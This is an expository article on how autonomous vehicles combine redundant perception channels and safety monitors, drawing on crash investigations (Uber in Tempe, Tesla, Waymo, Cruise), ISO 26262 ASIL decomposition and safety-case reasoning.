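An older Zoox job posting, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes a Collision Avoidance System that is probably the same layer or its predecessor. The system uses geometric algorithms and deep learning on raw sensor data to look for near-collisions along the intended path. According to the posting, it runs in parallel with the main AI but reads the vehicle's sensor suite, so the two systems probably share sensors. The posting also mentions tight limits on computing power, which would restrict how complex the second system can be.

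Zoox's patent application *Perception Collision Avoidance* describes a secondary system that can override the primary system when it predicts a collision or when the primary system has an error. The application does not establish whether Zoox's vehicles use this design.

An example with invented numbers shows why separate perception is valuable. Suppose 60 of 100 dangerous paths come from bad planning around objects that the main system detected, and 40 come from objects it missed. A checker that uses the main system's list of objects and catches 90% of the planning errors leaves 46 dangerous paths. If it also has its own perception and finds three-quarters of the missed objects, 16 remain. The three-quarters figure is the uncertain one because it depends on how often both systems fail in the same scene.

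### The case for one learned system

A maker can instead put most of its effort into a single learned system. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who work for a competitor of Tesla, classify Tesla's approach as camera-only and end-to-end. This label leaves out any smaller safety functions in the car.

Some companies that use layers support some of the arguments for this approach. Waymo reports that separate networks for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights become hard to maintain as a system grows, and that fewer, larger models make better use of its data. NVIDIA argues in its safety report that an end-to-end model avoids overcomplicated pipelines and handles scenes more as a whole. Cameras are also cheaper than LiDARs, so a maker can fit them to many more cars and collect more driving data.

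Another argument for removing sensors is that they can conflict. If a radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software must choose between them, and a poor sensor can make the car worse. Suppose a camera causes needless braking once in 1,000 hours and a radar once in 100. A car that brakes on either report will do so needlessly about every 91 hours, so removing the radar makes needless braking 11 times rarer. It also removes the chance of detecting an obstacle that the camera has missed. The designer could instead keep the radar and let it trigger braking only for obstacles it has tracked for some time, or use PGF. Sensor conflicts are therefore a weak reason to prefer a car that has no indication of its camera's errors, though they are a good reason to design the adjudicator carefully.

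Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz object that an end-to-end model trained to imitate people may learn common mistakes, such as rolling slowly through stop signs, instead of rarer correct behaviour. They also doubt that more data alone can cover enough rare events.

Their most specific objection, which they call the shortcut learning problem, applies even if the single network has a camera, a radar and a LiDAR. They demonstrate it with a small mathematical model in which the network must predict whether a hidden value is +1 or −1. The radar and the LiDAR each show the value directly, but each is independently wrong with probability ε. The camera's evidence is just as accurate, but the network has to multiply three inputs together to extract it.

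If engineers train one system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error falls to order ε². A single network trained on everything quickly learns the two easy signals, but its error then stays at about ε for a long time. The camera adds information mainly when the radar and LiDAR disagree, which happens in about 2ε of the examples. With ε at 1 in 1,000, that is one example in 500, so very few examples teach the network to use the camera. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz calculate that this plateau lasts about 1/ε times as long as learning the camera task alone would take.

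The model shows how adding sensors to one network can bring less benefit than expected. But it assumes independent errors, and a developer could train the camera part separately before joining it to the rest. Mobileye itself uses end-to-end learning for one output of its network, which produces driving commands directly. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider this acceptable as a redundant component with a relatively high failure rate.

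### What fleet crash rates can show

Waymo has reported crash rates for its whole fleet. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities. The figures cover more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to the end of 2025. They are the company's own, but the distance makes them considerably more informative than a demonstration or a simulated test.

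Even this distance, about 274 million kilometres, is short for measuring death rates. Average German traffic in 2019 would have caused about 1.1 deaths over the same distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of causing none.

The comparison with human drivers also reflects advantages that don't come from diverse channels. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) note in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that illegal and careless behaviour heavily affects human crash statistics, while a computer can't get drunk or send text messages. They argue that a maker must match human crash rates and also eliminate unreasonable risks.

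A whole-vehicle crash rate cannot show what any one layer contributed. If a car causes one serious crash in 10 million miles, its driving software might make one dangerous error in that distance, with a checking layer that never catches anything. The software might instead make 100 such errors, of which the layer catches 99. Comparing the fleet's crash rates before and after a software update seldom separates these explanations, because an update can change both the driving software and the checking layer.

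The same problem affects Waymo's claim that its miles have made the need for several types of sensor "clear". The miles show that a vehicle with cameras, radar and LiDAR can achieve a low crash rate. To show that it needs all three, Waymo would have to compare it with an otherwise similar vehicle that lacked one, or identify crashes that it would not have avoided without a particular sensor.

Records of the checking layer's interventions would be more informative. For each one, engineers could replay the scene in a simulator without the layer and see whether the car would have crashed. They would also need to count the needless interventions and search for dangerous paths that the layer accepted. Waymo's simulator would not provide a fully independent test, because Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the evaluation software from the same underlying model. An error in that model could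 affect both the car's behaviour and its test results.

None of these companies appears to have published such counts, although the number of events could be large. If a layer intervened once every 10,000 miles, it would intervene 17,000 times in 170 million miles. With an accurate simulator, that would be enough to estimate, to within one percentage point, the share of interventions that prevented a crash.

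## Crash investigations: which layers were present and which failed

Manufacturers seldom publish how often their layers fail, but details can become public after a crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes. Manufacturers must also report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The resulting documents describe what each layer did, sometimes to a tenth of a second.

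### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. According to the NTSB, it was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors first detected her, and it hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

A LiDAR, eight radars and a set of cameras fed one perception system, and Uber's software could brake in response to what that system detected. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency brake with their own radar and camera, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

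The table shows how Uber's software interpreted the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from LiDAR) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
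| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software did not work out where she was going. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of following that lane, while an unknown object had no goal and counted as stationary. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. Those positions led across the road, so extending them in a straight line would probably have shown much sooner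 that she was heading into the car's lane.

The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict such a crossing if it consistently classified someone as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing mid-block.

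All three kinds of sensor depended on the same classification and tracking software, so a fourth sensor feeding that software would have had little effect on this failure.

### One second without braking

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

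After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, it was too late to prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits and with no brake lag, it would have hit her at about 30 mph instead of 39. It would have needed more than a second to reach full permitted braking because Uber limited how fast deceleration could change. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. With the higher limit, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. The delay made the crash worse, but most of the lost time came from the earlier failure to predict her path.

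The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It attributes the distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. A human monitor therefore becomes less reliable as the driving system improves. Uber had also stopped using a second operator in each car about five months before the crash.

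### The emergency brake that Uber disabled

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching off the factory emergency braking system. The system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each might misinterpret the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems. Both are integration problems, not evidence that the factory system was poor at detecting pedestrians.

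Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The simulated car braked automatically 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. It avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo's system would have helped mainly by braking at once, since it would have had little more warning of the emergency than Uber's. In the simulation, it detected the pedestrian on a collision course at 50 metres, about three seconds after Uber's radar had first detected her, and it braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency.

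The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover plausible movements, so avoiding a collision in 17 of them does not mean the system had an 85% chance of avoiding the actual crash. The car was also travelling at close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. However, track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, give the simulation results some independent support. The tests recreated the crash with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

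When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it kept the factory brake active. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. It had also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. Uber reported that a later version of its software, run on the sensor data from the crash, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is a weak test, because engineers already knew which failure the software had to correct.

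### The Tesla crashes and the survey of fatal cases

In three fatal crashes, Teslas equipped with a camera and a radar did not brake automatically. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers a 2016 crash into a semi-trailer truck near Williston, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers a 2018 crash into a crash attenuator, a roadside cushion, in Mountain View, California. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* covers a 2019 crash into a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida.

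The two sensors may have failed to provide separate protection because of how the software combined them. A radar measures speed along its line of sight, so a trailer crossing the road can look like a stationary sign or bridge. Designers often make the car ignore such echoes unless the camera confirms an obstacle. The radar then adds no protection if the camera's network misses the trailer, which may happen if the network was trained mostly on the backs of vehicles.

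The tests that makers had to pass may also have contributed. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB recommended that official tests of collision avoidance include traffic safety hardware and the profiles of crossing vehicles, as quoted in a letter from NHTSA (2020). Omitting such obstacles from tests could leave the same gap in both channels.

A LiDAR monitor would plausibly have helped, because a trailer's side and a crash attenuator are large, solid surfaces. Speed would have limited the benefit. A car travelling at 108 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second needs 79 metres to stop. If the monitor detected the trailer at 75 metres, the car would hit it at about 28 km/h. The monitor would also have had to recognise that the car could not fit through the gap under the trailer.

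The drivers were supposed to be another layer. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to the Williston crash, and that complacency contributed to the Tempe crash.

Bansal and colleagues surveyed Tempe and three crashes that match these Tesla cases, and argued that failing to detect an obstacle's existence is the most common fault in such crashes. The three Tesla cases fit that description, but Tempe fits it less well because Uber's software tracked an object until impact. Bansal and colleagues' LiDAR monitor ignores anything already on the main system's list, so it would have done nothing if the pedestrian had stayed on Uber's list under the wrong class.

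The survey also consists almost entirely of cases from one agency, the NTSB. The NTSB investigated four crashes involving partly automated cars between May 2016 and March 2019, three of them fatal. It describes the Tempe crash as the first fatal crash involving a developmental automated driving system.

### Waymo's towed pickup, utility pole and gates

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

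Waymo attributes the crashes to a wrong prediction of the pickup's movement. The cars carried several kinds of sensor, but more sensors would not necessarily have corrected that prediction. The second car had its own sensors and computers, but it ran the same software and met almost the same situation, so it was far more likely to fail than Waymo's overall crash rate would suggest. Waymo began installing new software nine days later and eventually updated all 444 affected vehicles. Protecting the second car would have required a measure that worked within minutes, such as warning nearby cars or rerouting them.

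Cruise's software had a weakness similar to Waymo's. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes a fault that could make Cruise's driverless cars mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle. Cruise installed an update in March 2023, months before the Waymo collisions. Both companies' faults involved vehicles whose parts can point in different directions, though the faults were not identical. This suggests that separately developed systems can have difficulty with the same kind of situation, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

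In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
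- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- The car had no other object nearby to avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs this kind of estimate to avoid stopping for a plastic bag or tall grass. The car hit the pole because the pole's score was too low and the map did not mark it off from the road. The score and the map are different layers, but a pole in the drivable part of an alley may be unusual enough to cause errors in both. Waymo corrected the software and the map for 672 vehicles.

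A monitor that checked only for obstacles missing from the main system's list would not have helped either, because the perception system had detected and scored the pole. A separate collision checker could have helped if it treated every tall, solid object in the path as dangerous.

A longer series of collisions involved gates and chains. NHTSA cited seven, and Waymo later told it about nine more, the last in December 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and reports no injuries from the collisions. Chains are hard for even diverse sensors to detect because a chain fills few pixels in a camera image and reflects little radar energy, and a LiDAR monitor's beams can miss it, as they can any very thin object. Marking known chains on the map would protect against collisions without relying on detection, but only while the map is up to date. The car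 could also approach private entrances slowly.

### Cruise's wrong decision after an impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) published an investigation by its lawyers and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

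Before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software had correctly classified the woman and tracked her across the road. By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from the two reports and finds that tracking became intermittent two seconds before impact. The car braked too late, after detecting occupied space ahead. This general check did not rely on a tracked pedestrian and still worked after the more specific check had failed.

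Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the woman landed in the car's lane, would have prevented contact. The car issued the command 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Koopman objects that the industry promises faster reactions than a human's and that the car had not responded to earlier signs of danger.

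In practice, no computer could have recognised her and commanded the brakes the instant she landed, but a response 0.2 seconds later, followed by braking at 7 m/s², would have reduced the impact speed to about 11 mph. The comparison with a human driver is therefore a better excuse for the collision than for its severity.

Two errors combined to make the car set off again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Cruise explains that a collision detection subsystem determines whether the car should stay where it is or pull over, partly based on where the impact occurred. In this crash, the subsystem relied on an inaccurate track of the pedestrian and wrongly registered a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map.

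The subsystem was meant to provide protection after a collision, but it depended on the tracking that had gone wrong before the collision, so the two failures were not independent. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

A difference between the wheel speeds eventually put the car into a degraded state, which made it stop. Koopman cites an estimate from the lawyers' report that the car might otherwise have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. This layer used a physical signal that did not depend on recognising a person, which probably explains why it worked when perception had failed. But the signal appeared only because the car was already dragging her.

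Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without permission from remote staff, who connected while it was already pulling over. Such a rule would have been a simple layer, very different from the others. But it would also leave more cars blocking traffic after minor collisions, and Cruise was already in dispute with the city over cars that obstructed roads and emergency crews. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, affecting 950 vehicles according to NHTSA.

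Neither Uber's system in Tempe nor Exponent's analysis of the Cruise car identified a hardware or software failure. The components ran as built, so a fallback that waited for one of them to report a fault would not have taken over in either crash.

### What crash evidence leaves out

Crash investigations cover only cases where every active layer failed or acted too late, so they exaggerate how often layers fail for a shared reason. Suppose a driving system makes 10,000 dangerous errors, and 100 of them have a cause that also disables its monitor. If the monitor misses one in 1,000 of the others, about 110 crashes remain. Investigators would find a shared cause in nine out of ten of these crashes, even though the monitor prevented almost 99% of the possible crashes.

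Most of those prevented crashes would appear only in the company's logs. Needless braking is also hard to find in public records, unless another car runs into the vehicle from behind. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some may have followed needless braking, but the NTSB does not break them down by cause. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

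The documents also omit technical details needed to judge the layers. Cruise published Exponent's analysis with long passages blacked out. Manufacturers write their own recall reports, and Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in all three of its reports. In its report on gates and chains, Waymo attributes the 16 collisions to how the cars either detected the barriers or responded to them, but doesn't say how many were of each kind. A second sensor might have prevented the detection failures, while the response failures would have needed a different planner or an independent collision checker.

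## What safety standards and safety cases ask of separate channels

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, addresses malfunctions, whereas the components in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes ran as built. A claim of independence has its greatest practical value under this standard, because a manufacturer who can show that two channels are sufficiently independent may develop each less rigorously than it would a single channel.

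### Splitting a requirement between two channels

Under ISO 26262, engineers give each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well a driver could control it. ASIL D requires the most rigorous design, analysis and testing. Parts without a safety requirement need only ordinary quality management (QM).

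A complex component may be unable to meet ASIL D or may cost too much to develop to that level. ASIL decomposition lets engineers split one requirement into two redundant ones with lower levels. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits. The table applies them to the requirement "detect an obstacle in the vehicle's path and brake in time".

| Split of ASIL D | Camera channel with a learned detector | LiDAR channel with a written rule |
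|---|---|---|
| Equal | B | B |
| Unequal | A | C |
| All on one channel | QM | D |

Anything both channels rely on, such as the brakes themselves, stays at level D.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives two main conditions for the split: the channels must be "sufficiently independent", and each must meet the original requirement. The golf cart's LiDAR distance channel would fail the second condition, because it depended on the camera to recognise a vehicle first. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the channels are not independent enough, both go back to ASIL D.

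The levels are not failure probabilities, so engineers cannot multiply them. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, explains that the method addresses systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and is not meant to relax the requirements for random hardware failures. The paper also reports that some companies had applied the method in ways that did not fully match its intent.

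### What dependent-failure analysis must rule out

To justify the split, engineers look for common-cause failures and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one channel makes the other fail. The table gives examples for two channels that both use neural networks.

| What the channels share | How both could fail | Is it a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | One electrical fault switches off both | Yes |
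| Computer memory | One channel overwrites the other's data | Yes |
| Software library | A programming error corrupts both outputs | Yes |
| Training recordings | Neither network has learned to detect a person lying in the road | Not clearly |
| Weather | Fog hides the person from both sensors | No |

*Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019) gives a fault in the code for a commonly used network layer as an example of the software problem. Two networks with different structures could both contain that layer.

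Shared training data is harder to deal with. The part of the standard on decomposition (ISO, 2018) excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat may be working as designed. Two networks trained on similar recordings could therefore pass an analysis that covers only malfunctions and still miss the same people. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes extending the analysis to such shortcomings, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* suggests calculating how software faults and performance limits interact.

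Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, treat a wrong output from a network as a component failure. They propose three or more redundant networks that use different kinds of input, or that differ in model, training data and development team. They extend a hardware rule that requires no safety measure against three or more independent faults occurring together. This works only if the networks are independent, but Gottschalk and colleagues found strongly correlated errors in image networks even when the networks were trained on separate images. Morikawa and Matsubara also doubt that redundancy alone lowers the level each network must meet, since decomposition is the only method they know for lowering it.

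They describe a more common solution, shown in the last row of the first table. The learned detector is developed under QM, so nobody has to show that the network meets ASIL D, but an independent monitor must meet the full ASIL D requirement by itself. A monitor like Perception Simplex could do this for stationary obstacles above a set height in clear weather, but not for a child who runs out from behind a van. The manufacturer would therefore have to narrow the requirement, slow the vehicle down or find another way to protect the child.

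Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, require a statistical test to confirm that the two channels of a train's obstacle detector are independent. They concluded that a single learned channel could not achieve the required safety for driverless freight trains. Their design has two channels and a voter that acts on the shorter of the two measured distances and reports an error if the channels disagree for long. They prefer that one of the channels not use AI, but also allow two differently trained networks if these pass the same test.

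A statistical test for independence between channels can miss a correlation that matters. Suppose two channels each miss 1% of 10,000 test obstacles. If they are independent, they will both miss the same obstacle once on average, and a test at the usual 5% significance level will reject independence only if this happens four or more times. A pair that averages three joint misses in 10,000 has three times the joint failure rate that independence predicts, yet it would pass the test about 65% of the time.

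Independence also doesn't guarantee that the vehicle can keep driving after a fault. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard relies on the unstated assumption that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function switches itself off. That is reasonable for cruise control with an attentive driver, but a driverless car on a motorway still has to steer and brake after a fault.

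### Other standards and the rules for approval

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current while ISO prepares the third edition. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) gives late 2027 as the expected publication date. In 2026, ISO was taking comments on a draft standard for the part on software, and the comment period for a working draft of the part on decomposition closed in March.

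Three other documents cover more of what can go wrong with a learned detector. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by performance limits rather than malfunctions. It calls for identifying conditions, such as glare, that trigger dangerous errors, and then improving the function, restricting its use or adding protection, which can include a different kind of sensor. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles and treats redundancy and monitoring as possible measures alongside better data and training. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for an autonomous vehicle, including an account of common-cause failures, but does not prescribe particular sensors.

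Government rules also tend to leave the architecture to the manufacturer. UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires manufacturers to explain how their design keeps the system safe. It lists redundancy and diversity as possible provisions, and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles take a similar approach. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard based on careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, the 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, tests whether a car brakes for vehicles and pedestrians and avoids braking needlessly, but does not require two kinds of sensor. A manufacturer that claims its channels are independent must therefore usually make that case itself.

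### A safety case for a detector and its monitor

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. TIGARS used the Claims, Arguments, Evidence format. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is the factual basis for it, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support. A side claim justifies that reasoning.

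The following safety case fragment, with invented numbers, covers a camera with a learned detector and a LiDAR with a rule-based monitor. Its top claim is that, on dry, level roads in clear weather at up to 58 km/h, at most one in 10,000 stationary obstacles at least half a metre tall is missed by both channels, and the vehicle stops for the rest.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
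|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1% of these obstacles | Labelled recordings from the roads where the vehicle will drive | Engineers have retrained the detector since the test |
| The monitor catches at least 99% of the obstacles the detector misses | A geometric proof, and 300 recorded detector misses that the monitor caught | The recordings contain few surfaces that absorb laser pulses |
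| After either channel detects an obstacle 30 metres away, the vehicle stops in time | Track tests that measure the delay and the braking distance | The delay grows when the computer is busy |
| The monitor's needless braking does not create an unacceptable risk | Records of ordinary driving | The test routes had few parked cars or hedges |
| These claims will still hold after an update | The same tests, repeated before each release | The update adds new misses that the test recordings don't contain |

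The "one in 10,000" figure is 1% multiplied by 1%. This calculation does not require independence, because the second 1% applies only to obstacles that the detector has already missed.

The 300 recorded misses support the second 1% limit with 95% confidence. If the engineers also have 95% confidence in the limit on the detector's miss rate, they can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. Collecting the 300 misses takes about as many obstacles as testing the two channels as a pair. The geometric proof is a further reason for confidence if its conditions held when the detector failed.

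If the engineers had instead multiplied the channels' overall miss rates, the side claim would have had to state that the channels were independent. Bloomfield and colleagues note that outlines of safety cases often leave out side claims to save space, although a real case must justify them. A reviewer could therefore read an outline like this without seeing its most doubtful assumption.

The "doubts" in the table are what Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call defeaters in their templates for safety arguments. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. For example, finding that both channels missed the same ten obstacles in a test of 10,000 would rebut the top claim. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt a claim but does not show that it is false. An example is the discovery that all 300 detector misses came from sunny afternoons. The engineers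 could then revise the safety case by adding misses from other conditions or by restricting the claim to sunny afternoons.

Bloomfield and colleagues write that calculating how much each remaining doubt should reduce confidence is a research topic. In many cases, engineers must instead judge whether they have answered the doubt well enough. That judgement is easier to check when they write the doubt beside the claim.

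### What TIGARS recommends

Bloomfield and colleagues call diversity a sound principle and recommend it for making safety mechanisms more dependable and reducing the trust placed in any single learned component. They advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to estimate failure correlation from experimental data where possible. They also recommend safety monitors where feasible. They advise varying networks' data, structure and development software, and Morikawa and Matsubara similarly propose using different development teams as well.

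TIGARS calls for manufacturers and operators to weigh these benefits against the extra complexity and the larger attack surface (the places where an attacker could interfere). A second camera network may bring its own software library, data connection and updates, all of which need protection. The software that combines the two networks can also fail or be attacked.

The correlation between two detectors' misses in ordinary traffic is also not a reliable guide to how often they will fail together under attack. They might miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 ordinary encounters, but an attacker who finds one pattern that hides an obstacle from both can use it repeatedly. Engineers therefore need a separate security analysis, even if the joint miss rate on recorded traffic is very low.

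### Trust the architecture or measure the whole vehicle?

Robin Bloomfield, who led much of the TIGARS work, and John Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that engineers can trust a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely. They consider this infeasible for learned components, so they want designers to surround those components with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional means. They contrast this approach with efforts to make the learned component itself trustworthy.

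In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call these two aims "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". They argue that testing is not enough, because engineers also need to know how a system works and how it fails. For a self-driving car, they would treat each learned component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its output while the car is driving. They urge governments to require or encourage external monitoring, diversity, separation between parts and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

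Perception is the hardest part of this proposal. *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, by Bloomfield and Rushby, explains that a vehicle needs an accurate model of its surroundings, but nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by learned perception. A guard therefore needs its own perception, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept may also have to be learned. They ask for AI-based checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor".

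Engineers probably could not demonstrate this without large-scale testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider insufficient evidence for the main system. Littlewood and Rushby's argument also doesn't apply to a learned checker with known errors, because it concerns a checker that may be perfect. The case for simple guards is therefore strongest for hazards they can handle, such as a stationary truck that a LiDAR rule can detect in clear weather, and much weaker for hazards such as a cyclist about to turn.

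This leaves room for the opposing view, that people should judge a learned driving system by how often the whole vehicle causes harm. Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers is evidence of this kind. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a similar criterion, a "positive risk balance" against human driving, as common for vehicles that drive without constant human supervision. It notes that this criterion can conflict with ASILs, which have their own built-in level of acceptable risk. Morikawa and Matsubara also list a measured rate of dangerous failures and a record of safe use among the possible ways to justify a learned component.

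Whole-vehicle statistics have the advantage of reflecting both the crashes a guard prevents and those it causes by braking needlessly. They also reflect planner and adjudicator errors that no one thought to mention in a safety case.

A good crash record can't replace knowledge of how the vehicle fails, particularly while there are too few miles to measure the death rate accurately. After an update, miles driven on the old software are weaker evidence about the new version. Retraining the camera network may invalidate a measurement of how often the two channels fail together, but it doesn't affect a proof about a LiDAR rule as long as the rule, sensor and brakes stay the same.
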